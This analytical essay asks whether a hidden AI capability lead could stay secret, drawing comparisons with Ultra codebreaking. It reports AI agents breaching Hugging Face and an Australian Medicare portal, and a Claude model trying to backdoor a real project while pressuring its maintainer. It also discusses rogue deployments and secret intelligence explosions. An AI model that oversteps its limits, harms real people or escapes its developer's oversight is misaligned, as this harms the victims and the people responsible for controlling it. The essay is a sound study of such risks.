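AI Futures Project explores a much larger gap in its scenario "AI 2040: Plan A", which it presents as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The agreement has to work even though one side might withhold some chips for a secret project.

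Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes how the two governments would look for existing chips. Most are in giant data centres, and inspectors would trace the others through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The scenario estimates that they could find 98.5%. The missing 1.5% of the world's 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026 would be about 225,000.

One branch of the scenario assumes that the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents and that the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029. A government could realistically gather 500,000, which is fewer than smugglers had already brought into China by the end of 2025, according to Epoch's median estimate. To reach 200 million, the world's stock would have to grow about thirteenfold in three years.

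With 1/400 as much compute as the rest of the world, the covert project would be about 2.4 years behind if the earlier growth rates continued and its methods were equally good. That probably exaggerates the gap, because no single developer would control all 200 million. The scenario assigns about half of them to AI research and development. If the largest developer had a tenth of that half, it would have 20 times the covert project's compute, and the project would be a little over a year behind.

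A treaty changes this calculation because it slows the frontier while the covert project continues. If the open projects stood still and the covert project improved its methods threefold a year, the covert project could close a 400-fold gap in about five and a half years. A small isolated team might not improve that fast, but it could also learn from advances made elsewhere. In the scenario, the open projects therefore grow mainly by adding chips, because methods, unlike chips, can leak to a secret project.

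### Hiding a project in ordinary industry

Katzke and Futerman doubt that a superintelligence project could stay secret. They expect rivals to monitor its energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers, and they say satellites and other intelligence systems would easily observe the massive data centres it needed. They therefore think China would probably realise if the United States were close to success. They consider treaty verification promising for the same reasons.

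That last step is weak, because most of the promising verification methods need the other side's cooperation. The argument from large-scale construction is better, but Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that it depends on how developers build AI. Training spread across many sites, or algorithms that need much less compute, could make a project harder to distinguish from civilian work.

Another view is that a determined government could hide the chips in a factory that already uses a lot of electricity, such as a steelworks. The electricity needed depends on the chips. At Colossus 2's ratio of power to computing, 500,000 H100-equivalents would need about 420 MW, or at least five sites under 100 MW each. With the less efficient Huawei chips at Horinger, the same computing capacity would need about 1,050 MW and, at that site's estimated cost, about $40 billion to build. Cooling would require more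 electricity, although newer chips would probably reduce both figures by 2029.

Hiding the chips in a steelworks would give outsiders an ordinary explanation for what they saw, as reconnaissance aircraft did for British attacks on convoys. Analysts would expect a steelworks to have substations, cooling equipment and a heavy demand for power. But if the chips used the furnaces' electricity, the plant would produce less steel, and thermal images might show that the furnaces had gone cold. If the furnaces kept running, the plant would need a larger power supply. The government would also have to obtain the chips without suppliers, smugglers or its own officials revealing where they went.

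Katzke and Futerman are probably right about a project that needs the world's largest data centres and is trying to hide its existence. Their argument is much weaker for a project that spreads a few hundred thousand chips over several industrial sites, though such a project would probably be behind the frontier unless it had an exceptional method of its own. The argument is weaker still for an established AI company, which can build the world's largest data centre openly and keep secret only what its researchers have achieved there.

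## What using an AI system on the world shows

A company can hide an advance inside a well-known data centre until it uses the resulting system on other people. What outsiders learn then depends on how the company uses it. Customers who pay for a model find out what it can do and usually who made it. The victim of a computer intrusion may learn neither, and a trader who loses money to an AI system may not know that anything unusual has happened.

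### Testing a rival's released model

Releasing a model publicly reveals the most about its capability, because a foreign government can then test it on any task it likes. In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in this way. The model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its weights (the numbers it learned in training), so CAISI could run it on servers of its own choosing.

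CAISI (2026) tested V4 and several American models on nine sets of tasks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It chose the sets before seeing the results. The tasks in two of them were not public, which made it hard for any developer to train a model on the answers. CAISI also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results to check that it had set V4 up properly.

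CAISI combined the scores with a method that psychologists use for exams. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model completes the task is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the successes and failures, then put the abilities on a scale where every extra 200 points triples a model's odds of success. V4 scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 completes half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

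Overall, V4 was about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own figures had implied a gap of only two months. V4 scored 96% or 97% on three mathematics contests, almost matching GPT-5.5, but it scored 44% on CAISI's private software test, where GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI is part of the US government, which would like American AI to be ahead, but CAISI chose the tests in advance, which made it harder to favour American models.

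Governments can also test a new model quickly. A week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result is better evidence of how the models compare than of what they could do to a real company.

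A government cannot test a rival's codebreakers by giving them sample messages and counting how many they read. It could send a false message in a cipher it suspects the rival has broken and watch for a reaction, but the rival might recognize the trick, or read the message and do nothing.

Testing a released model sets only a lower bound on what its developer can do. DeepSeek may have had a better system that it had not released, or could have run V4 with more compute than CAISI did. Released weights show a model's size and design but not the data or training methods behind it, and outsiders can learn even less about a model available only through its developer's website.

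Releasing a model does not always reveal who developed it. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, many people used an anonymous model called Ox Alpha before the Chinese company Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai, confirmed that it was the developer.

### What rivals do after a release

Rivals also learn from a release that something can be done. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. OpenAI published graphs showing that more of this training improved o1's results, but did not publish the method. It also hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons. Rivals could otherwise have trained their own models to imitate that reasoning, a technique called distillation.

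DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025, along with the weights and a paper describing the training. DeepSeek trained R1 on problems whose answers a program could check, rewarding it for correct answers. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the delay between proprietary models, which only their developers can run, and open-weight models with the same scores. R1 was 130 days behind, exactly the time since the o1 preview. Outsiders took years to match GCHQ's secret work on public-key encryption, though far fewer people were working on that problem.

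The short delay does not prove that o1 led DeepSeek to the method. DeepSeek was already close behind OpenAI. Its V3 model, released in December 2024, had matched GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier flagship, on SemiAnalysis's combined score. DeepSeek may have begun work on reasoning before o1 appeared. But o1 at least showed that the approach was worth a large investment, which DeepSeek would otherwise have had to find out for itself.

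Announcing a capability without releasing it widely may not preserve a lead for long. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking skills, and gave it only to selected organisations so that they could repair their software first. Five months later, researchers at Anthropic reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) that a Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.3, also had strong hacking skills. CAISI had also rated it the open-weight model with the strongest cyber skills. In Anthropic's tests, simple methods got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, though Anthropic competes with the model's developer, Zhipu, and has a commercial reason to criticise its safeguards.

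Raschka's latest estimate of the lag is 93 days, as of 3 December 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the score of the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days before that date. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November, and it will keep growing until someone releases a better open-weight model.

Other estimates are longer. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. For cybersecurity alone, UK AISI estimated four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar figure for GLM-5.3. *How far behind are open models?* gives a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers prepare their models for the public tests.

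All these figures compare public models. Raschka points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A company that kept a system private for six months before releasing it would have had a lead of those six months plus the three or more that rivals then needed to catch up.

### Three intrusions in 2026

An AI system that breaks into other people's computers can leave records there, and the victims have good reason to study them. Three incidents in the summer of 2026 show how much those records can reveal. All three happened by accident while developers or testers were working with the models.

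Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, discovered in mid-July that an intruder had reached some of its internal datasets and login credentials. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributes the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks without human direction. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) describes tens of thousands of automated actions over one weekend. Hugging Face used its own AI tools to help reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events.

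Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent had attacked it, but not which model had powered the agent or who was responsible. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI announced that its own models had carried it out, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not yet released.

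The logs therefore contained the work of an unreleased frontier system, and Hugging Face's staff, who know AI well, did not identify it as one. They might have with more time. But they learned what it was only because OpenAI came forward, which an owner trying to hide a secret AI would not have done.

The intrusion also points to a risk that codebreakers do not face. A decrypted message does nothing on its own, but an AI system can attract attention by doing something its owner never intended. Anyone who wants to keep such a system secret has to control the system as well as the people who know about it.

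The breach in Australia took much longer to come to light. On 18 June an OpenAI model got into four government systems, including a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the model reached both public and non-public files. The timeline comes from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on news reports and OpenAI's account.

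| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The model gained access | 0 |
| Mid-August | OpenAI found the breach while reviewing old records | About 58 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible | 84 |
| 11 September | Staff read the email | 85 |
| 15 September | The agency told Australia's signals intelligence service | 89 |
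| 22 September | The agency first asked OpenAI for details | 96 |

The Australian government did not know about the breach for 84 days, so it could not draw any conclusions from it. OpenAI took about two months to notice what its model had done, and it was searching old records only because of the Hugging Face intrusion. If Hugging Face had missed that intrusion, the Australian breach might have stayed unknown for much longer.

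Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to report the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that reveal delays within the Australian government too.

In the third case, the organisation running the models noticed the problem. UK AISI was testing the hacking skills of several models in July when some of them acted against real people who had nothing to do with the test. In the worst instance, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (The Hacker News, 2026) says the attempt lasted 34 hours and was challenged. It failed, and UK AISI found no real-world harm. The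 incident was public by 5 August, when *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* (Moon, 2026) reported it.

The maintainer could see a suspicious contribution and some insistent strangers, which an ordinary human attack could also produce. UK AISI knew which model it was running and could read the model's reasoning, but it did not publish its explanation of the behaviour until 23 October, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

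*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind that explanation, found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, so an outsider could not have identified Mythos 5 from this behaviour alone.

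These cases support claim 2 only in part. Each system left evidence, but only Hugging Face is known to have recognised an AI attack from its own records, and it could not identify the system's owner. A deliberate operation would probably be harder to trace, because its planners would try to disguise it and not confess. The public record also omits unnoticed intrusions, so it cannot show how often AI systems escape detection.

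### Effects that pass for human work

The usual reply to claim 2 is that people may mistake a secret AI system's work for skilled human work or ordinary progress. Hackers broke into computers, engineers designed better weapons and traders beat the market long before AI could help them. The owner of a secret system can therefore credit such results to people, much as reconnaissance flights served as a cover story for Ultra.

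A few years ago, an intrusion run entirely by an AI agent would have been strong evidence that somebody had an unusually advanced system, but by late 2026 the intruder could have downloaded a publicly available model. The number of possible suspects has grown too. When CAISI tested earlier DeepSeek models in September 2025, it reported that downloads of the company's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January.

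This cover works best when the secret system is only slightly better than the public ones. If it is far better, its owner has to limit its use or risk producing results that no known model or team could have produced. The owner could wait for public models to catch up, which might take less than a year at recent rates, but by then most of the lead would be gone.

Some uses are much easier to disguise than others. The table compares four of them, and its entries are judgements rather than findings.

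| Use | What outsiders see | Ordinary explanation | What might expose a secret AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons design | A finished weapon, often years later | Good engineers or stolen plans | Sudden advances in several unrelated fields |
| Trading | Prices, and sometimes profits | Skill, luck or inside information | Very large profits in many markets at once |
| Influence | Posts, messages and shifts in opinion | Sincere people or paid writers | Many accounts that behave alike |
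| Cyber operations | Logs, missing files and broken systems | Skilled hackers or a public AI model | Extreme speed, or many difficult attacks at once |

Weapons design is the easiest use of a secret AI system to hide. The AI system does its work before outsiders see anything, and the weapon need not show who or what designed it. Governments already keep weapons research secret, so secrecy around a laboratory would not look strange. But building and testing a weapon can take years, and rivals may have equally good AI before the weapon is ready.

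Trading is nearly as easy to disguise and pays much sooner. The people on the other side of a trade seldom know whom they are dealing with, let alone how that person decided to trade. Renaissance Technologies, an American investment firm, has earned extraordinary profits in its main fund since the late 1980s, and outsiders know about the profits but not the methods. An owner who tried to make too much would move prices and attract regulators, so trading is better cover for someone who wants a steady income than for someone who wants to dominate a market.

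The covert Swiss experiment showed that a single message in an influence campaign is easy to pass off as human. A large campaign is riskier because it needs many accounts, and social media companies look for accounts that act together. The owner may also find it hard to tell whether the campaign changed anyone's mind.

Cyber operations are the hardest of the four to disguise, because their victims keep records and have reason to investigate. They can still be worth the risk when the owner needs secrecy only briefly. A spy who copied a file on 18 June could have used it all summer before anyone in Canberra opened the email.

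## AI kept and used inside its developer

A developer can avoid most of the evidence that releases and intrusions create by using its AI system only for internal work. Such use is the strongest objection to claim 1, that an AI system benefits its owner only once the owner deploys it. The results can be valuable for years before they leave the company, if they ever do.

### Quiet uses, and when they show

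A developer can keep an AI system's benefits hidden longest by using it for AI research. The system writes code, runs experiments and suggests new methods, producing a better AI system that can work on the next one. The developer has a reason to keep waiting because each round increases the eventual benefit. That benefit has to become visible when the developer needs revenue, wants to use the system against a rival, or fears that competitors are about to catch up.

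Of the ways a government could use AI secretly, analysing intelligence it has already collected is the most like passive decryption. An AI system could read millions of stored intercepts that no human team would get through, and outsiders may never notice the benefit. During the Washington naval conference of 1921, American codebreakers read telegrams showing that Japan, if pressed, would accept six tons of battleships for every ten American tons, although its negotiators were asking for seven. The Americans held out for six and got it, which the Japanese could have taken for ordinary stubbornness.

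A plan made with AI becomes visible to outsiders when somebody carries it out, and a design for a weapon or a drug becomes visible when it is first tested or manufactured. But if a simulation shows that a design would fail, its owner saves the cost of building it and outsiders see nothing.

Claim 1 therefore fails for some intelligence analysis. It holds for most research, planning and design, but only after a delay, during which the system's effects give a rival no strategic warning.

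### OpenAI's record of its pretraining

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published measurements of its own progress that outsiders had never seen. They cover pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The model gives every possible next token a probability. The loss is the average penalty for giving the correct token too low a probability:

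L = −(1/N) × Σ ln(pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a model gives the correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.25 and 0.9, the penalties are 0.69, 0.22, 1.39 and 0.11, and the loss is about 0.60. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, here about 1.8, which means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 1.8 equally likely tokens.

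In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most of what AI systems can do comes from training in prediction, and that developers should use perplexity as a common measure for safety standards. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thinks the need for shared safety measures matters more.

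Two days later METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier AI, published an analysis of the figures, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). OpenAI had measured the loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022, on the same set of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the results and looked for the date when the slope changed. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the typical probability its models gave to the correct token rose by about 2% a year before the break and 17% a year after it.

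The figure of seven is uncertain because few of the models came after February. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as four to ten, depending on how the analyst fits the trend. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve comes from the way OpenAI measured it, and that OpenAI admits its set of test code is small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so such a change can alter the loss even if the model has not improved. That could distort the early part of the curve but would not by itself explain a break in 2026.

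### What outsiders could have known

Nine months passed between the break in the trend and its publication. During that time OpenAI released several of the models concerned, and anyone could test them, but their test scores did not reveal the change. Techkoll reports no matching break in two indexes that combine results from many tests, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's own.

Outsiders could not easily measure the loss either. OpenAI's test code is private, and customers get the model after a second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards it for good answers. This stage can greatly improve a model while leaving its loss almost unchanged. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

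METR researchers have suggested why the trend in test scores shows no break. Apart from their loss, models differ in how well they use a long series of tokens to work through a problem, and improving that skill can raise test scores even when the loss hardly changes. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and nearly all the progress in that period came from training after pretraining. If pretraining then became the main source of progress, test scores could have kept rising at a similar rate even though the cause had changed.

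Some people think the change was already public knowledge. The forum post *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) points out that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Many people also believed that OpenAI had struggled to scale up its pretraining for the previous two years. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the accumulated improvements, and then used computing power it could not use well before. The explanation is plausible and fits the date of the break, but gw offered it after seeing the curve, when it was much easier to know which of an executive's many remarks mattered. An analyst in the spring could have expected better pretraining without knowing whether it would be twice as fast or seven times as fast.

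This was less clearly a hidden advantage. Loss fell faster, but test scores did not rise to match, so OpenAI gained little it could use against anyone at the time. A rival would have found the loss data useful mainly as a forecast. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that loss can predict how strong a model will be after pretraining, before the developer has finished it. OpenAI's chart also includes an unreleased model, which Don't Worry About the Vase places a further step ahead of GPT-6.2. A spy who had seen that model's data point in the summer would have learned something about OpenAI's next product that no test of its current one could reveal.

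Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the equivalent curve for Anthropic on 4 December. METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though the change is less clear. The two companies test on different data, so outsiders still cannot use the curves to tell which one is ahead.

### A faster research programme at Anthropic

Anthropic's use of AI in its own research is a more direct test of claim 1, because the benefit came from work inside the company. METR staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's summary of the results, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), reports that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, measured on the company's version of the ECI (95% confidence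 interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

Before that, the public had only hints. In July, Kwa (2026) argued in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* that AI coding tools had at least doubled what each researcher could do. Kwa based this on standard economic assumptions and Anthropic's statement that its contributors were adding eight times as much code a day as before AI. In August, Anthropic published a document saying that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it gave a central estimate just below two but called a figure above two plausible. METR, which read both versions, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

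The small gap between 1.97 and "not yet 2" mattered because Anthropic used a factor of two as an early-warning threshold. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models had plausibly crossed the threshold.

Even after METR published, readers had to take much of its case on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep back information "that could accelerate other AI developers", so it was willing to reveal roughly how fast it was going but not how it achieved that speed.

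Two well-informed readers drew quite different conclusions from METR's report. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, wrote that AI was already much better at AI research than Davidson had realised. But nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread begun in 2024 and still running, argued after the report that anyone could have seen Anthropic's acceleration in the ECI scores of its public models. Those scores began to rise about twice as fast in late 2025. OpenAI's had done the same in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models and AI agents were not yet good enough to have caused the acceleration. Anthropic may simply have made the same improvement a year later.

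Both can be partly right, since METR also thinks that other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. Anthropic's models were on sale, so outsiders could see that they were improving faster, but not how much of the work AI had done. A rival needs to know this because a one-time improvement in training speeds up progress only for a while, whereas AI that speeds up research may keep accelerating it.

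Outsiders can also overestimate what AI does inside a company. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google have published on their own use of AI. It looks at the length of the tasks, in human working time, that AI can complete with an 80% success rate. Estimates from public test scores were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Real research is messier than a test, so a government that extrapolated from test scores might wrongly think a rival's research was nearly automatic.

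### The olympiad model and the gap since then

In July 2025, OpenAI announced that one of its models had achieved a gold-medal score at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians, by solving five of the six problems. OpenAI said it would not release a model that good at mathematics for several months. AI Frontiers uses the model as its example of a hidden frontier system.

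Outsiders knew about this model only because OpenAI told them. It solved contest problems on OpenAI's own computers and affected nobody else, so they would have had no evidence of it otherwise. Secrecy would not have kept OpenAI ahead for long, though. Google DeepMind announced the same score within days, which means at least two companies had reached this level privately at almost the same time. As with public-key encryption, hiding a discovery could not stop another organisation from making it.

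More recent evidence suggests that the gap in capability can be small. Anthropic let METR plot some of its internal models beside public ones. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) noticed that two of the internal models had the same dates as public models and took each pair to be versions of one underlying model. The scores within each pair differed by only 1.6 or 1.7 points. Anthropic's scores were rising by 29 points a year, so the difference equals about three weeks of progress.

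That reading depends on a guess about which models the anonymous points represent. It also compares versions of the same model, so it does not show how far ahead a completely new model might be. Faster progress makes each month of secrecy more valuable. At 29 points a year, a developer that kept its newest models to itself for six months would open a gap of more than 14 points.

Outside evaluators can examine this gap directly if the companies give them access. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study, conducted between March and June, of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Such studies make secrecy harder, but a company that wanted to hide a large lead could refuse to take part, or show METR everything except its best model.

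### Secret intelligence explosions

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems do most AI research and improve so fast that they soon reach superintelligence. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* considers whether a company could go through one without telling anybody.

A company would have several motives for secrecy besides having less need to sell its best systems. Competitors who learned of its progress might speed up, and foreign spies would try harder to steal the system. Its own government might shut the project down or take it over. The government might instead encourage the secrecy, since military projects are secret by default.

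The essay also takes five objections seriously:

| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| Training may need contact with customers | The company can go on selling weaker models |
| Foreign intelligence services would find out | The public could still be ignorant |
| Too many employees would know | AI workers could replace many of them |
| Data centres are too big to hide | Most of the building happens beforehand, and centres serving customers look much the same |
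| Investors want to see users and revenue | Revenue from weaker models, or a government, could pay |

The second reply is an inference from the essay's concern with public decisions, and it holds only if the company's aim is to hide its AI from the public. A company that hides its AI mainly to stop rivals from racing gains little if the most dangerous rival knows about it.

The essay's reply about cost is stronger now than when the essay appeared in 2025. Its mid-range guess is that an intelligence explosion would cost $10 billion to $100 billion. The four largest American technology companies are projected to average at least $150 billion in capital spending in 2026, so one of them could pay for the project out of its ordinary budget.

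The value of secrecy depends on how much the AI speeds up its developer's progress. A company that progresses m times as fast as its rivals for t years gains (m − 1) × t years of lead, measured at the rivals' pace. At METR's estimate of about two, six months of secrecy would gain only six months of lead, assuming rivals had not sped up as well. At ten times the normal pace, the same six months would gain four and a half years. A six-month lead would be hard to turn into dominance before rivals caught up, but a lead of four and a half years could be decisive before anyone noticed it.

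The essay's conclusion that such secrecy is somewhat unlikely but plausible still seems about right. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both published more about their internal progress than they had to, which is evidence against such secrecy, but neither had a decisive lead to protect at the time. A company with a tenfold speed-up would have far more reason to keep quiet, and according to the essay, outsiders probably wouldn't notice an intelligence explosion in time if it took only a few months.

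### The people who know

Every person who knows a secret can reveal it. Suppose each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so in a given year, independently of the others. With 20 people, the secret has a 98% chance of lasting the year. With 1,000 the chance is 37%, and with 7,000, about the staff of Bletchley Park in early 1944, it is less than 0.1%. Ultra stayed hidden from the public for almost three decades, so the real risk per person must have been far lower. Most of the staff saw only a small part of the work, and wartime loyalty and the law bound them to secrecy. AI researchers, by contrast, often have friends at competing companies and may work for one of those companies next year.

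AI could shrink the number of people who need to know. The essay describes a scenario in which a very small team of scientists directs thousands of AI workers, and the company can monitor those workers constantly and erase their memories. The company could move the remaining staff to other projects to avoid a conspicuous wave of departures. But AI workers may not keep a secret reliably. METR's study of internal models concluded that the models plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which AI agents run without their developer's knowledge. Such agents could expose a project even if every human employee kept it secret.

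Researchers who change employers spread methods more than news. A researcher may keep a promise not to reveal the old company's results and still know which experiments are not worth trying. That knowledge helps the new employer, even though the public learns only about the job change.

A whistleblower who tells the public or the government about a secret internal AI system still has to be believed. AI companies and their staff have made so many dramatic claims that a post announcing an intelligence explosion might be dismissed as hype. According to the essay, people are likely to take a claim more seriously if the AI has caused harm in the real world, but a purely internal system has not done so. Records of the system doing research by itself would be better evidence, but an employee who copied them could be fired or sued.

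Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected some AI company employees who report a catastrophic danger. It also requires the largest developers to send the state summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Officials could therefore learn about a dangerous internal system without the public finding out.

A rival is most likely to learn an algorithmic advance through theft. A model with a trillion adjustable numbers takes up about a terabyte at one byte each, and copying that much data may set off an alarm. But the idea behind an advance can be short enough to remember, like DeepSeek's central method for R1, which was to reward a model for answers that a program can check. A spy who memorized such an idea would leave no file transfer to find. The rival would still have to work out many details and would need enough chips to use them,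 so the theft would shorten its delay but not eliminate it.

The victim may also keep quiet about a theft. In early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI employees discussed their work and took details of the company's AI designs. OpenAI told its staff that April, but the public found out only from a newspaper report in July 2024.

Thieves have even less reason to reveal a stolen advance, because doing so could expose their source. An advance can therefore become known to one rival and stay secret from everybody else, as happened with Ultra. John Cairncross, a Soviet spy at Bletchley Park, was passing decrypts to Moscow about thirty years before the British public learned that they existed.

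## General AI capability and specific codebreaking advantages

Claim 3 depends on the difference between a broken cipher, which concerns one target, and AI, which is general. If Berlin had learned what John Cairncross was telling Moscow, it could have ended Ultra by changing its ciphers. A government that discovers a rival's lead in AI has no single system to change, so the lead should survive any one countermeasure. The lead should also be harder to hide, because many people will want to use it for many purposes.

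### What one countermeasure can end

On 1 February 1942 the German navy added a fourth rotor to the Enigma machines on its Atlantic submarines as a precaution, without knowing that Britain was reading its messages. Bletchley Park could not read the submarines' traffic again until December, but it kept reading other Enigma networks, including the German air force's.

A hidden AI system is more like the whole of Bletchley Park than like one broken key. If its owner uses it to get into a ministry's computers and the ministry repairs the flaw, the system can look for another, or the owner can give it different work. Its persistence (the chance that it stays usable if left unused) therefore depends mainly on how quickly rivals build something as good, and very little on what any one target does.

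Claim 3 is right about durability, but it compares unlike things. A broken cipher is one product of a codebreaking office, which can go on to attack the next cipher, as Bletchley Park did in 1942. A single software flaw that an AI system finds is as narrow an advantage as a broken cipher, and as easy to lose. AI differs from a codebreaking office more in its range, since the same system can also design weapons or write software.

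Changing a cipher protects only future messages, so a codebreaker who has recorded the old traffic may keep learning from it for years after the change.

### The odds over many uses

Suppose that each time the owner uses a hidden capability, outsiders have a chance q of tracing the result back to it. If the uses are independent, the probability that all n of them escape is:

P = (1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 0.02, the secret has a 36% chance of surviving 50 uses and less than a 2% chance of surviving 200.

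| Chance of tracing each use | Survives 10 uses | Survives 50 uses | Survives 200 uses | Uses until exposure is as likely as not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 82% | About 690 |
| 2% | 82% | 36% | 1.8% | About 34 |
| 10% | 35% | 0.5% | Almost never | About 7 |

An intelligence agency with a secret general AI system would soon get requests from the army, the police and trade negotiators, and 200 uses is not many for a whole government.

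Codebreakers, however, also face a risk of exposure that grows with each use. The Allies acted on Ultra repeatedly, and each sinking gave the Germans another chance to ask how the British had found the ship. The number of conspicuous uses matters more than the range of subjects they cover. Two hundred attacks on convoys might expose a secret sooner than two hundred unrelated pieces of scientific advice.

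The uses are also unlikely to be independent, which can help the owner a great deal. Suppose there is an 80% chance that outsiders have no way to recognise the system's work, and a 20% chance that they have a method that catches each use one time in ten. The average chance of tracing a use is still 2%. But the secret now has an 80% chance of surviving 50 uses, and almost the same chance of surviving 200, because repeated use doesn't give outsiders a method they lack.

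Each use can also make the next one riskier for the owner, because investigators may compare cases. If the chance of being traced starts at 2% and rises by a tenth of a percentage point with every use, the secret has about a 10% chance of surviving 50 uses, compared with 36% if the chance of being traced stayed at 2%. Churchill's warning against "too close a coincidence" was about this kind of accumulation.

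The owner can also choose what to use the system for. If 40 of 50 possible uses each have a 0.1% chance of exposing the system and the other ten each have a 9.6% chance, the average is again 2%. An owner who pursues all 50 has about a 35% chance of keeping the secret, while one who gives up the ten risky uses has a 96% chance. The calculation therefore supports claim 3 only for an owner who cannot or will not be selective.

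### A prime number shared by many servers

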